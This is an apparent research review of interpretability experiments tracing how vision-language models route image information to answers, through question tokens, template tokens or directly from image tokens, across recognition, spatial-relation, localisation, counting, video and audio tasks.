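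The photographs are less evenly spread across the tasks. Relations have 1,846 photographs from five datasets and localisation has 3,407 from two, but recognition has only 146, with questions that Neo and colleagues wrote for their own experiments. Most of these questions are "What is the person holding?", so the results for recognition in photographs come from quite a narrow set of questions.

In the paired-patching experiments, each picture has a partner with a different answer. For relations and localisation in photographs, the partner is a mirror image, so these pairs cover only "left" and "right". The patching results for "above" and "below" come only from drawings.

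### Which tokens does the answer follow?

In the main test, Salazar and colleagues replaced the question tokens' hidden states in every layer with those from the partner picture. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the question tokens for three sizes of Qwen3-VL. All other answers followed the image tokens.

| Task | Pictures | Pairs (4B model) | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
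| Recognition | Drawings | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations | Drawings | 200 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 100.0 |
| Relations | Photographs | 959 | 91.4 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Localisation | Drawings | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | Photographs | 1,770 | 89.9 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

Recognition and spatial relations mostly used different routes. When the model had to name what a person was holding, 59 of the 61 answers followed the image tokens. When it had to say where one object was in relation to another, at least nine in ten answers followed the question tokens in five of the six tests. The exception was the 8B model on drawings, where about a fifth of the answers followed the image tokens. The 32B model's answers never did, so this doesn't look like a trend with size.

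The result for relations is strong evidence for the question route, since the wording was identical in both runs.

The recognition result is slightly weaker evidence for the direct route. It shows that the model did not take the object's identity from the question tokens, but the template tokens, which the researchers left alone, could have passed it on. It is therefore an inference that the answer position reads the image itself. Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA makes more mistakes when this position can't read the object's patches, which supports the inference.

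### Why does localisation change with the picture?

Surprisingly, the route for localisation differed between drawings and photographs, even though the question has the same form for both. All the answers about drawings followed the image tokens, while about 90% of those about photographs followed the question tokens.

Salazar and colleagues suggest that when a scene contains several objects, the model may first have to find the right one. In a photograph of a street, it has to find the dog among the cars and people before it can report the dog's position, and the token "dog" is a natural place to collect that information. A drawing with a single red circle doesn't require this search, because the model could report the circle's position without using the words "red circle".

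This is plausible, but photographs also differ from the drawings in background, lighting and object size. Adding more shapes to the drawings would be a better test. The relation drawings come close to this test, because they differ from the localisation drawings only by a second shape in the centre. That shape never moves, so the position of the outer shape is enough to answer the question in both tasks. Yet the model used the question tokens for relations and not for localisation.

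But Salazar and colleagues changed both the question and the drawing, so either could have changed the route. Asking "Where is the red circle in the image?" about the relation drawings would separate the two. If the answers followed the question tokens, the second shape would be enough to change the route. If they still followed the image tokens, the change would have to come from the question.

Qwen3-VL-4B handles the drawn localisation task oddly, but this probably doesn't explain the route. On the unaltered drawings, its most likely word was "center" in 184 of 400 cases. Salazar and colleagues still counted these answers as correct, because they compared only the probabilities of "top", "bottom", "left" and "right". When the prompt listed those four words, the model produced the right one every time, and the answer still didn't depend on the question tokens.

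### One relation, layer by layer

Replacing states in one layer at a time shows when the content moves. Suppose the question is where a red circle is in relation to a blue square. The circle is to the left of the square in the original drawing and to the right of it in the partner drawing.

In the early layers, replacing the image tokens' states changes the answer from "left" to "right". Replacing the question tokens' states has no effect, because information about the circle's position hasn't reached them yet.

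In the middle layers, the question tokens now hold the information that the circle is on the left. Replacing their states with those from the partner run now makes the model answer "right", even though the image tokens still show the circle on the left. Replacing the image tokens' states no longer changes the answer, because the question tokens already contain the original information and the answer position relies on them.

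In the late layers, only the state at the answer position affects the answer. That position has already received "left" from the question tokens, and replacing its state changes the answer regardless of what the other positions contain.

This sequence appeared in all five sets of photographs as well as in the drawings. For recognition, by contrast, replacing the image tokens changes the answer until late in the model, when replacing the answer position changes it instead. Replacing the question tokens has no effect at any depth. Localisation follows the recognition pattern in drawings and the relation pattern in photographs, where replacing the question tokens in the middle layers produces nearly the full shift to the other answer.

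### Which changes to the prompt matter?

Listing the possible answers in the prompt made recognition rely more on the question route. Instead of "Answer with a single word", the prompt ended with "Answer only with" and the options, which were four shapes for drawings and 22 objects, such as "backpack" and "vase", for photographs. With this prompt, replacing the question tokens in the middle layers switched a substantial share of the answers to the object in the partner picture, whereas it had switched none with the original prompt.

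The options did not make the task much easier, since accuracy was already 100% for drawings and rose only from 97.9% to 100% for photographs. The likelier reason is that an option such as "square" gives the model a place to store whether the picture shows a square. Zhang and colleagues' knockouts also suggest this, because in two of their question types much more image information flowed to the correct option than to the wrong one.

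But a list of options also lengthens the question, adding positions that can attend to the image. Replacing the options with the same number of irrelevant words would show whether the model needs the options themselves or just the extra positions.

For relations and localisation, listing the options changed the restoration scores somewhat but not the route. Rewording the question had little effect on any task. The largest change for relations came with "State the position of the red circle relative to the blue square", which lowered the share of answers about drawings that followed the question tokens from 98% to 86.5%. For localisation in photographs, this share stayed between 83.7% and 93.5% across four wordings, and for recognition and localisation in drawings it was always zero.

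Salazar and colleagues also wrote the start of the model's reply, so that the decisive word came later. After "The red circle is located at the", 100% of the answers about relations in drawings and 95.7% of those in photographs followed the text. For localisation, the figures were 0% for drawings and 87.7% for photographs. The route therefore doesn't depend on the answer being the first word of the reply. But in this test they also replaced the states of the reply's opening words, which may have carried some of the content along with the question tokens.

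An instruction about which source to trust may also make the question tokens more important. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) examined prompts that tell a model whether to follow the picture or an accompanying text. Blocking the instruction tokens from reading the picture or the text did far more damage than blocking the words of the reply from reading them. Because this is a knockout result, it is weaker evidence of which route the model normally uses.

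### Other models

InternVL3.5-4B shows the same pattern as Qwen3-VL-4B, although replacing its question tokens has a somewhat weaker effect. LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly shows this pattern, but it uses the question tokens for localisation in drawings as well as in photographs. So image information doesn't always take the direct route when a picture has only one object.

It is not clear why LLaVA differs. It is a much weaker model, with 75.8% accuracy on localisation in drawings, and it was trained on different data. Its results for relations in drawings deserve little weight. It answered only 28.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 24.8% without a picture, so it can't have used the pictures to get both answers right in many pairs.

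### The word "dog" holds the dog's position

If the question tokens carry spatial relations, we still need to know which tokens do so and in what form. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that studied attention sinks) examines the words that name the objects. It uses photographs from COCO-Spatial, a dataset about where objects are, and questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?"

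The mirror-swap experiment used paired patching, one layer at a time, with a photograph and its mirror image. Swapping all the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded in later ones, while the effect of swapping all the text tokens grew with depth.

The growing effect of the text tokens isn't good evidence for the question route, because "all the text tokens" includes the answer position, whose effect grows with depth on either route. In a third, more informative swap, Kang and colleagues replaced only the words for the two objects, and the answer shifted only in a narrow band of middle layers. These words do not include the answer position, so they must have been carrying the objects' positions in those layers.

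As a control, the researchers changed the colours in the photograph instead of mirroring it. The results were mostly noise, with apparent shifts of up to 20 times the difference between the two runs. This control is weak because their measure divides the effect of the swap by the effect of changing the picture, and changing the colours hardly affects the model's answer about whether the dog is on the left. Dividing by such a small effect produces large, meaningless values even if the swap does almost nothing.

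### How to extract a location vector

The hidden state at "dog" contains a lot besides the dog's position, such as the meaning of the word. To isolate the position, Kang and colleagues pasted computer-made objects onto random backgrounds at each point of a four by four grid, keeping the question the same. They then averaged the state of the object's word over all the positions and subtracted this average from the state for each position. What remains depends on where the object is. Averaging over many objects removes most of what is peculiar to any one of them:

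v(i, j) = average over objects of [h(object at i, j) − average of h(object) over all positions]

Here h is the hidden state at the object's word in some layer, and v(i, j) is the location vector for column i and row j.

To see why this works, suppose there are only two positions and each state is a single number instead of a vector. The state at "dog" is 5 when the dog is on the left and 7 when it is on the right, and the state at "cat" is 10 when the cat is on the left and 12 when it is on the right. The averages are 6 for "dog" and 11 for "cat". Subtracting each word's average from its states gives −1 for left and +1 for right with both animals, so the difference between dogs and cats disappears.

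Kang and colleagues extracted these vectors from 11 models using 86,400 pictures. In the middle layers, the vectors formed a rough grid that matched the positions in the picture. The same grid appeared when the question was just "Is there a dog or a cat in the image?", so the word for an object picks up the object's position even when the question isn't about position. This fits Salazar and colleagues' finding from noise-image patching that the question tokens hold content the model normally gets elsewhere.

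### Reversing left and right

Finding positions in the object words doesn't prove that the model uses them. Kang and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state during a run to see how the answer changes. For an object on the left, they added the location vector for the right and subtracted the one for the left:

new h = h + v(opposite column, same row) − v(own column, same row)

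This reversed the model's preference between "left" and "right" in about 64% of cases (the median over 11 models). Random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5%.

The difference is clear, but the experiment has weaknesses. The researchers scaled each location vector to five times the length of the hidden state it was added to, which is a drastic change. They also reported results for the three layers where steering worked best and measured the random vectors in those same layers, which favours the location vectors. Finally, an intervention that only made the model choose between two words at random would reverse half of its judgements, and 64% is only 14 points above that.

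The more specific tests are better evidence. In LLaVA, moving an object's location vector sideways changed the model's preference between "left" and "right" but not between "above" and "below", which general damage to the hidden state would not explain. It also matters which words the researchers steer:

| Judgements reversed (%) | Steering the object words | Steering "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|
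| Qwen 3B | 81.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 72.4 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA 7B | 46.3 | 26.2 |
| LLaVA 13B | 48.3 | 15.3 |

In runs without steering, when LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a wrong answer about a photograph, the positions that Kang and colleagues read from its object words tended to be wrong too. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if the model bases its ordinary answers on those positions.

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, connected the object words to the picture more directly. They tested LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B on drawn scenes with three objects. Replacing the image tokens with those from a scene where two objects had swapped places changed the positions recorded at the object words and, averaged over all layers, reversed 51% to 69% of the answers. Steering the object words in the best layer reversed 75.0%, 93.8% and 87.5% of the answers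 in the three models, while steering in random directions reversed far fewer.

The model needs information about which object the question is about, as well as where the objects are, because "Is the circle to the left or right of the square?" and "Is the square to the left or right of the circle?" have opposite answers for the same picture. Song and colleagues found that the hidden states of the object words also hold this information, along a separate direction. Strengthening it made the models slightly more consistent. In photographs, Pixtral got both versions right for 72.3% of question pairs, up from 69.1%.

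Information about spatial relations may go through the question tokens partly because the image tokens can't mark which object is being located and which is the point of reference. The image tokens hold the objects' positions, but the causal mask keeps them from attending to the question that follows. The tokens for the object words can hold both the positions and each object's role in the question.

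The comparison also doesn't seem to be specific to pictures. When Song and colleagues described the same scenes in words, steering the object words reversed 54% to 87% of the answers from the three vision-language models, and 46% to 65% of those from the language models they were built from. This supports the idea that vision-language models apply a method that language models already use for text.

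### Looking things up and comparing them

Salazar and colleagues tentatively propose that the model gets the attributes of things from the image tokens, and mainly uses the question tokens to identify what the question refers to and to combine information. Under this rule, the direct route is a shortcut for questions that only require looking up an attribute, while comparing or locating things usually requires the question tokens.

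The rule explains the contrast between recognition and relations, and it reconciles two studies that seem to disagree. Kang and colleagues asked for a comparison between two objects and found that the answer passes through the question tokens. Cui and colleagues asked for the colour of a square and found signs that the answer position reads it from the image tokens. Both studies are about space, but Salazar and colleagues class the second as recognition because its answer is an attribute.

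Localisation in drawings doesn't fit this pattern as easily. The task is to locate something, but two of the three model families do it without relying on the question tokens. They may be looking up a lone shape's position like any other attribute, since the vision encoder has already marked the image tokens with it. That alone wouldn't explain why the route is different in photographs, where the encoder marks positions too.

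Colours can also go through the question tokens. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues used pairs of pictures in which two objects stayed in place but exchanged colours. Swapping the middle-layer states of the colour words in the question changed the model's answer, whereas swapping those of the object word had little effect. Colour is clearly an attribute, so the rule fits this result only if choosing between colours named in the question counts as a comparison. That would also explain why listing the options affects recognition.

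Counting is harder because the model has to combine information about many objects. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 100 pairs of pictures with different numbers of black dots, for example three and five. They patched one group of tokens in one layer at a time. Up to layer 15, the image tokens determined the answer. Their influence then fell sharply, while the last prompt token's influence rose to a peak at layer 23. Patching the tokens of the user's instruction had a negligible effect at every layer.

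So the model combined many objects into one number without depending on the question tokens. Che and colleagues found the same pattern in InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't show the same transfer to the last token, but it counted correctly in only 24% of the dot pictures, so there were few correct counts to trace.

Counting dots may be a form of looking up. Che and colleagues point out that with pictures this simple, a basic classifier can get the number right over 99% of the time even before the model has processed the input. But if the model could read the number that easily, it is hard to see why Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 76% of the dot pictures right.

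Recognition in photographs contradicts another possible rule, that the question tokens become important whenever the model has to pick out one thing among several. "What is the person holding?" requires the model to pick out one object in a crowded scene, yet those answers almost never followed the question tokens. The rule does fit the localisation results, since the photographs contain other objects and the drawings don't. It also fits the results for the dots, which all count equally, so the model doesn't have to pick one out.

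The look-up rule is therefore a reasonable first guess for Qwen and InternVL models when the prompt doesn't list the options, but it isn't reliable enough to predict the route for a new task. One problem is that "looking up" is defined only by the results. A classifier trained on the image tokens as they enter the language model could provide an independent definition by measuring which answers can already be decoded from them. If the rule is right, those answers should take the direct route, and researchers could predict the route before doing any patching.

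## Why do studies of the same models disagree?

Two interventions can suggest different routes even in the same model. When Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B's image tokens and question tokens conflicting content, nearly all the model's answers about objects in photographs matched the image tokens. But when they blocked the answer position from attending to image tokens in every layer, the model named the objects as accurately as before.

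The table below shows how much their attention knockouts changed accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows the results of noise-image patching, as the percentage of previously correct answers that the model still got right when only the question states came from the real picture.

| Task and pictures | Answer position can't read image | Question tokens can't read image | Answer position can't read question | Right from question states alone (%) |
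|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Relations, drawings | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Localisation, drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 | 81.9 |
| Relations, photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 | 94.9 |
| Localisation, photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 | 95.8 |

Qwen3-VL-4B almost never needs the direct route. The exception is Controlled CLEVR, a set of scenes with two objects, where accuracy fell by 9.6 points, from 94.6%. The first column of numbers doesn't show this drop because it is hidden in the average for relations in photographs.

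The last column suggests why the knockout had so little effect. The answer position comes last, so cutting it off from the image leaves the question tokens' states the same as in the ordinary run. When Salazar and colleagues inserted these same states into the run on noise, the states were usually enough for a correct answer.

Localisation in drawings looks like an exception only because the model gave the word "center" a higher probability than any of the four allowed answers, which kept the restoration score at 0.08. When the prompt listed those four words, the score rose to 0.80, and the model's most likely word was correct every time.

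However, the question states seem to encode the position less strongly than the full run does. Without the list, the correct word was among the five most likely in all 400 ordinary runs, but in only 295 of the 400 runs on noise. The 100% in the table doesn't show this loss because Salazar and colleagues compared only the allowed answers. They scored the knockouts the same way, so the model's confidence can fall considerably even where the table shows a zero.

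### A model in which either route is enough

A small numerical example can reproduce the whole pattern. Suppose a photograph shows a cup, its partner shows a book, and the answer position adds up the evidence from two sources:

evidence for "cup" = 3 × image tokens + 1 × question tokens

Each source counts as +1 if it holds the cup, −1 if it holds the book, and 0 if the answer position gets nothing from it. The probability of "cup" is 1 / (1 + e^(−evidence)), so the model answers "cup" whenever the evidence is above zero.

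| Experiment | Image tokens | Question tokens | Evidence | Probability of "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | +1 | +1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Block the direct route | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Block the question route | +1 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Take question states from the book photograph | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Take image states from the book photograph | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Noise image with the original question states | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.73 |

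The model answers "cup" in every run except the one that uses image states from the book photograph. This result matches what Salazar and colleagues found for recognition.

Blocking the direct route still lowers the probability of "cup" by 26%. Zhang and colleagues measured probabilities, so they would have counted this as a clear effect.

Paired patching can also understate a contribution. The question tokens supply a quarter of the evidence in the example, but swapping them gives a restoration score of only about 0.10. If both weights were doubled, making the model more confident, the score would be 0.02. So although swapping the question tokens has no visible effect in recognition, they may still contribute to ordinary answers.

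### Backup or rerouting?

Salazar and colleagues say their models switch to the question route when the direct one is unavailable. They relate this to self-repair in text models, where other components partly make up for the ones that researchers disable. Those text models still perform worse, whereas the vision-language models kept almost all their accuracy, so Salazar and colleagues consider their result a stronger form of self-repair.

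The numerical example suggests some caution about both claims. In it, the question tokens contribute exactly 1 before and after the direct link is cut, so nothing is rerouted, and accuracy is unharmed even though three quarters of the evidence is gone. Showing that a model reroutes would require measuring what the answer position receives from the question tokens and finding that it grows when the direct link is cut. Some growth is automatic, because attention knockout increases the weights on all the remaining positions. Comparing the size of the effect with that in text models would require measuring changes in probability as well as accuracy.

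Independent evidence suggests that vision-language models have spare capacity. To find which attention heads bring image content to the text, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, disabled one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B as it named the main object in a photograph. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the right word's score.

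They then disabled random groups of heads 10,000 times for each photograph and estimated each head's contribution from the results. A fairly small set of heads was enough to bring the score to 80% of its normal value, but they had to disable many more to push it down to 20%. The gap was wider in larger models, which suggests that they have more redundant heads. If so, cutting one link is a worse guide to ordinary behaviour in a large model than in a small one.

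Backup also works in the other direction. Relations in drawings depend on the question tokens, which determined 98% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers when the two sources disagreed. Yet the model still got 89.5% right when its question tokens couldn't read the image at all. In photographs, the same knockout lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 50.2%, compared with 26.4% for a black image. The share of the image's value that survived was

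(50.2 − 26.4) / (85.1 − 26.4) = 23.8 / 58.7 ≈ 0.41

So other token positions could supply about two fifths of the benefit of having the image, even for the task that relies most on the question tokens.

### LLaVA doesn't fit

The account fits LLaVA-1.5-7B much less well. When Salazar and colleagues stopped its question tokens from reading the image, shape recognition fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same score as with no image, even though the answer position could still read every image token.

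The other tasks show the same thing. These are accuracies in per cent, with the question tokens cut off from the image in the "blocked" columns:

| Questions | LLaVA, ordinary | LLaVA, blocked | LLaVA, no image | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, blocked | Qwen, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | 100.0 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.5 |
| Localisation, drawings | 75.8 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.0 |
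| Relations, Controlled CLEVR | 67.4 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 94.6 | 53.4 | 25.0 |
| Relations, COCO photographs | 55.2 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 76.8 | 49.3 | 36.6 |
| Localisation, COCO photographs | 46.4 | 25.3 | 25.6 | 55.6 | 38.6 | 25.2 |

On nine of the ten datasets, LLaVA ended within two points of its score without the image. Qwen always kept some benefit from the image. InternVL3.5-4B resembles Qwen here, and its performance did not drop at recognising or locating drawn shapes.

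Paired patching suggests that LLaVA also has a route that bypasses the question tokens, which it uses for recognition. On recognition, swapping LLaVA's question states has no more effect than it does in Qwen. If these tokens carried the shape to the answer position, the swap should have changed the answer.

One possible explanation is that the question tokens carry other information about the picture, such as the shape's location, that the answer position needs before it can read the shape. The two drawings in a recognition pair differ only in the shape, so its location is the same in both. Swapping the question states would then do no harm, while cutting them off from the image would remove the location. Guo and colleagues' finding that question tokens help later tokens attend to the right part of the image makes this plausible. A pair of drawings that differed in both shape and position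 would test it.

Another possibility is that the knockout disrupts LLaVA for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. Fan and colleagues showed that LLaVA's text tokens need something to attend to in the earliest layers, and Salazar and colleagues applied the knockout to every layer, including those. But the losses that Fan and colleagues repaired were only a few points, far less than the 75.5 points lost in the knockout.

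Kim and colleagues' results support the explanation that blocking attention disrupts the model in some way. Instead of blocking attention, they replaced what the heads read from the image with averages over 100 other photographs, which leaves the model a normal-looking image to attend to. In one test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the question tokens received only these averages, yet the right word kept nearly 80% of its normal score. The model could therefore recognise the photograph's main object without the question tokens reading that photograph.

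The tasks aren't identical, since a main object is usually easy to find, while a drawn shape can be at any of four edges. Kim and colleagues also measured the right word's score rather than accuracy. Using average image content to repeat Salazar and colleagues' knockout on the drawings would show how much of the collapse the blocking itself causes.

### Template tokens as a third carrier

Kim and colleagues also tested which text tokens need the image. Their prompt asked "What is the main object in the image?", requested a single word and ended with the assistant marker. They kept only the most important attention heads and removed the image content from one text token at a time. The score dropped substantially when they removed it from the final token or from parts of the word "ASSISTANT", but not when they removed it from the question's tokens.

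LLaVA's tokenizer splits "ASSISTANT:" into five tokens. When only the first token, the third and the final colon could receive image information, the score was 97.7% of what these heads achieved when all text tokens could receive it. Across ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families, the role tokens and the final token together preserved 82% to 99% of the score achieved with all text tokens.

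Kim and colleagues propose that information about the request first moves from the question tokens to the role tokens and the final token. Certain attention heads then use this information to retrieve the relevant image content.

This doesn't prove that the question tokens play no part in ordinary recognition. Kim and colleagues had already removed the heads that weren't needed to reach 80% of the score, and a backup route through the question tokens may have depended on those heads. Their experiment shows that the model can answer without the question tokens taking up image content, while Salazar and colleagues' noise-image patching shows that a model can also answer when the question tokens are the only source of that content. Both findings can be true if either source is enough on its own.

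The template tokens complicate the explanation of the original puzzle, however, because Salazar and colleagues never blocked them. When Qwen's answer position couldn't read the image, the object's identity could have come from the question tokens, as the researchers suggest, or from role tokens that had read the image. Noise-image patching shows only that the question tokens could have supplied it. The question states alone recovered 81.9% of the answers about photographs, while the knockout caused no loss in performance, so the template tokens may have supplied some of the rest. Noise in the image positions could also have lowered the recovery, which was 91.7% with a black image.

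Cutting off both the answer position and the question tokens from the image at the same time would distinguish between these explanations. If recognition still worked, the template tokens would have to be carrying the image information. Salazar and colleagues cut only one link at a time.

When Qwen's answer position can't attend to the question tokens, information about what the question asks must reach it through the template tokens. Kim and colleagues' results come only from recognition tasks, so they can't show whether the template tokens also carry image information about spatial relations.

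They do suggest that "direct route" is a slightly misleading name, because when an answer follows the image tokens in paired patching, the image information may have passed through "ASSISTANT" first.

### Question words or image patches?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that image information reaches the answer through the question tokens, while Neo and colleagues concluded that the answer position extracts it from the image tokens. Both used attention knockout on LLaVA-1.5, but their experiments had little else in common:

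| | Zhang and colleagues | Neo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Questions | Six types, three of them with options | Open questions about an object |
| Answer position | The colon after "ASSISTANT" | The word "a" in "It is a" |
| Hidden from the answer position | The whole image, or the question | The object's patches, or the other patches |
| Layers blocked | Nine at a time | Ten or eleven at a time, or all |
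| Measure | Probability of the answer | Performance relative to the ordinary run |

Model size probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in the 7B model. The number of layers blocked probably doesn't explain it either, since Neo and colleagues saw a loss even when they blocked ten layers.

Differences in the questions explain the disagreement better. Salazar and colleagues found that listing the possible answers moved Qwen3-VL-4B from the direct route towards the question route. More than half of Zhang and colleagues' questions listed the options, while none of Neo and colleagues' did. QueryAttr, the only question type in which Zhang and colleagues saw a slight effect of the direct link, also has no options. This explanation is an extrapolation, though, because Salazar and colleagues compared prompts with and without options only in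 Qwen.

The drop that Neo and colleagues found is also stronger evidence that the model used the direct link than the absence of a drop in Zhang and colleagues' study is evidence that it didn't. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026), which uses the same kind of knockout one layer at a time, treats the result as a measure of what direct attention at that layer adds, since the indirect paths stay open. On this reading, Zhang and colleagues' result is that the direct link adds little to what the other paths already provide.

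Neo and colleagues never blocked the question tokens from attending to the image, so they could not detect the route through the question tokens. Kim and colleagues attribute the performance that remained after Neo and colleagues' knockout to the role tokens, which could still attend to the object's image tokens.

### The same model, with and without a loss

Two results for LLaVA-1.5-7B still disagree. When Neo and colleagues hid about 33 image tokens from the answer position in all layers, performance fell by a third. When Salazar and colleagues hid all 576 in all layers, shape recognition fell by half a point. If hiding image tokens only removed information, hiding more of them should not do less damage.

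Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Salazar and colleagues' model had to rank the right shape above three others, which is easier than producing the name of a small object from the whole vocabulary.

The remaining patches may also mislead the model. If the answer position can see a bed but not the book lying on it, the direct route still supplies evidence, but for the wrong object. In the numerical example, suppose the visible background counts as −0.5 instead of 0:

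3 × (−0.5) + 1 × (+1) = −0.5

There is some evidence that reading directly from the image tokens can lower accuracy. InternVL3.5-4B located objects in photographs from Visual Genome, a large annotated collection, with 27.6% accuracy, which rose to 41.2% when the answer position was cut off from the image. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the direct route sometimes acts as a noisy competing signal.

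It is not known whether this explains the loss Neo and colleagues found. They hid the object's surroundings and the rest of the picture in separate tests, but did not report a test with the entire image hidden. Salazar and colleagues asked Qwen these questions with the entire image hidden and found no loss, but their published knockouts of LLaVA don't include these questions. Asking LLaVA the same questions with the entire image hidden would show whether the background causes the loss.

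### Locations in words or in patches?

Kang and colleagues traced spatial answers to the object words, but Cui and colleagues traced them to the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues attribute this difference to the task.

The two studies also used different questions and pictures. Kang and colleagues' questions usually helped the model by including both possible answers, as in "to the left or right of the cat", while Cui and colleagues' questions about coloured squares didn't list the colours. Kang and colleagues mainly used ordinary photographs, and Cui and colleagues mainly used pictures of three evenly spaced items.

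But the task can't be the whole explanation, because Cui and colleagues also tested relations in COCO-Spatial, the dataset that Kang and colleagues used. They improved the answers by strengthening position information in the image tokens at the point where these enter the language model. This result is compatible with the question route, because the stronger information may still move from the image tokens to the object words and from there to the answer.

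Kang and colleagues' own account requires something of this kind. They derive the location vector at an object word from the position codes of the patches it attends to:

location vector ≈ M × (position code of the object's patch − average position code)

M is a fixed matrix that combines the steps attention uses to copy content from an image token to a word. Kang and colleagues call this a highly simplified model, but a linear fit based on it explained about 85% of the variation in the location vectors. On this view, the encoder supplies the location and the object word receives it, so the two studies describe successive steps of one process.

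The word "dual" in Cui and colleagues' title can also mislead. It refers to two sources of position information, the encoder and the language model, and both place this information on image tokens. They call the language model's weaker mechanism secondary, but it is not the question route. It is another example of backup, because it became decisive only after they removed the encoder's position information.

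A difference in timing is harder to explain. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the image tokens stopped mattering after the middle layers. In Cui and colleagues' main model, Qwen2-VL-7B, changing the image tokens still changed the answer at about layer 23 of 28. Looking up a colour may happen later than comparing two positions, but the pictures and models also differ. One could test the effect of the task on Cui and colleagues' drawings by asking either for the colour of the square to the left of the green one, or whether the red square is to the left or right of the green one, and patching the same image tokens in both cases. If the task explains the difference, those tokens should lose their influence several layers earlier for the question about left and right.

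## Do the same routes appear with video, sound, longer answers and other model designs?

Nearly all the experiments so far use one picture, one question and an answer of a word or two. Video is only slightly different, because a video model usually receives a series of still frames followed by the question. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025), by a different group from the one that studied LLaVA's attention heads, repeated Zhang and colleagues' knockouts on four video models and again found the route through the question tokens.

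### Video adds a step before the question

Their main model was LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which they trained further on videos. It received eight frames of 144 tokens each. The questions came from TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark in which the order of events matters, for example whether someone is putting on a jacket or taking it off.

Blocking the answer position from the video made little difference. Blocking the other two links lowered the probability of the correct answer, at different depths. The table gives the largest average drop in any group of neighbouring layers, for questions about opposite actions like the one with the jacket:

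| Model | Question can't read video | Layers | Answer position can't read question | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | −29.1% | 11–15 | −28.4% | 21–25 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B | −35.0% | 11–15 | −46.8% | 21–25 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | −18.5% | 11–15 | −19.1% | 26–28 |

To test whether these links are enough, the researchers cut the direct link in every layer and left the others open only at the depths where the knockouts had shown an effect. Accuracy on TVBench fell from 51.5% to 51.2% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and changed by at most two points in the other models. Cutting the same number of links at random lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy to 40.1%. So these models don't need the direct route for TVBench, though they may still use it when it is open.

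With video, information also moves between frames. The encoder handles each frame separately, so the language model has to connect them. When Kim, Kim and Han stopped video tokens from attending to earlier frames in the first half of the layers, LLaVA-NeXT-7B lost between 18.0% and 60.8% of its correct answers, depending on the task. In one case its description changed from "standing up" to "sitting down". When they did the same in the second half of the layers, the model lost at most 1.7%.

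Information seems to take the same route whether the model answers correctly or not. When the model got questions about opposite actions wrong, the links from video to question and from question to answer position mattered at depths similar to those for correct answers. The errors apparently arose earlier, when the model combined the frames.

All of these questions list their options, and most of the information that reached the answer position came from the correct option. When the researchers turned the questions into unfinished sentences without options, such as "The gray cube moves to the", information reached the answer position both from the question tokens and directly from the video. Salazar and colleagues found a similar difference for objects in pictures, using patching instead of knockout. The route therefore seems to depend more on the question's format than on whether the input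 is a picture or a video.

### Sound travels with the picture

*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) studies models that process a video together with its soundtrack, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. In the input, short stretches of video tokens alternate with short stretches of audio tokens, and the question comes after them. The questions are multiple-choice and about people speaking, so the answer is always one of four letters.

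Sound and video information moved into the question tokens in the middle layers, then to the answer position in the late layers. The knockouts showed no direct flow from the sound or video tokens to the answer position. Answers to questions about what someone says relied on both sound and video, while answers to others relied mainly on video. The second group included "Who speaks the most quietly overall?", perhaps because the options identify the speakers by their hair, moustache or glasses.

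The missing direct route deserves some caution. The researchers analysed only correct answers, but Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got just 42.24% of the benchmark right, and guessing would give 25%. If the model either had the answer or guessed at random, the share k that it really had satisfies

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.4224, so k ≈ 0.23

The other 19 points, nearly half of all the correct answers, would be lucky guesses. A guess doesn't depend on the video or the sound, so guesses make every link look less important than it is. The drops along the question route are large enough to show up anyway, but the drop along a weak direct route might be too small to detect.

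The answer position in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B suddenly puts a lot of attention on the video in the model's last five layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues traced this to attention sinks. Hiding both video and sound from all text tokens in those layers left accuracy at 42.52%.

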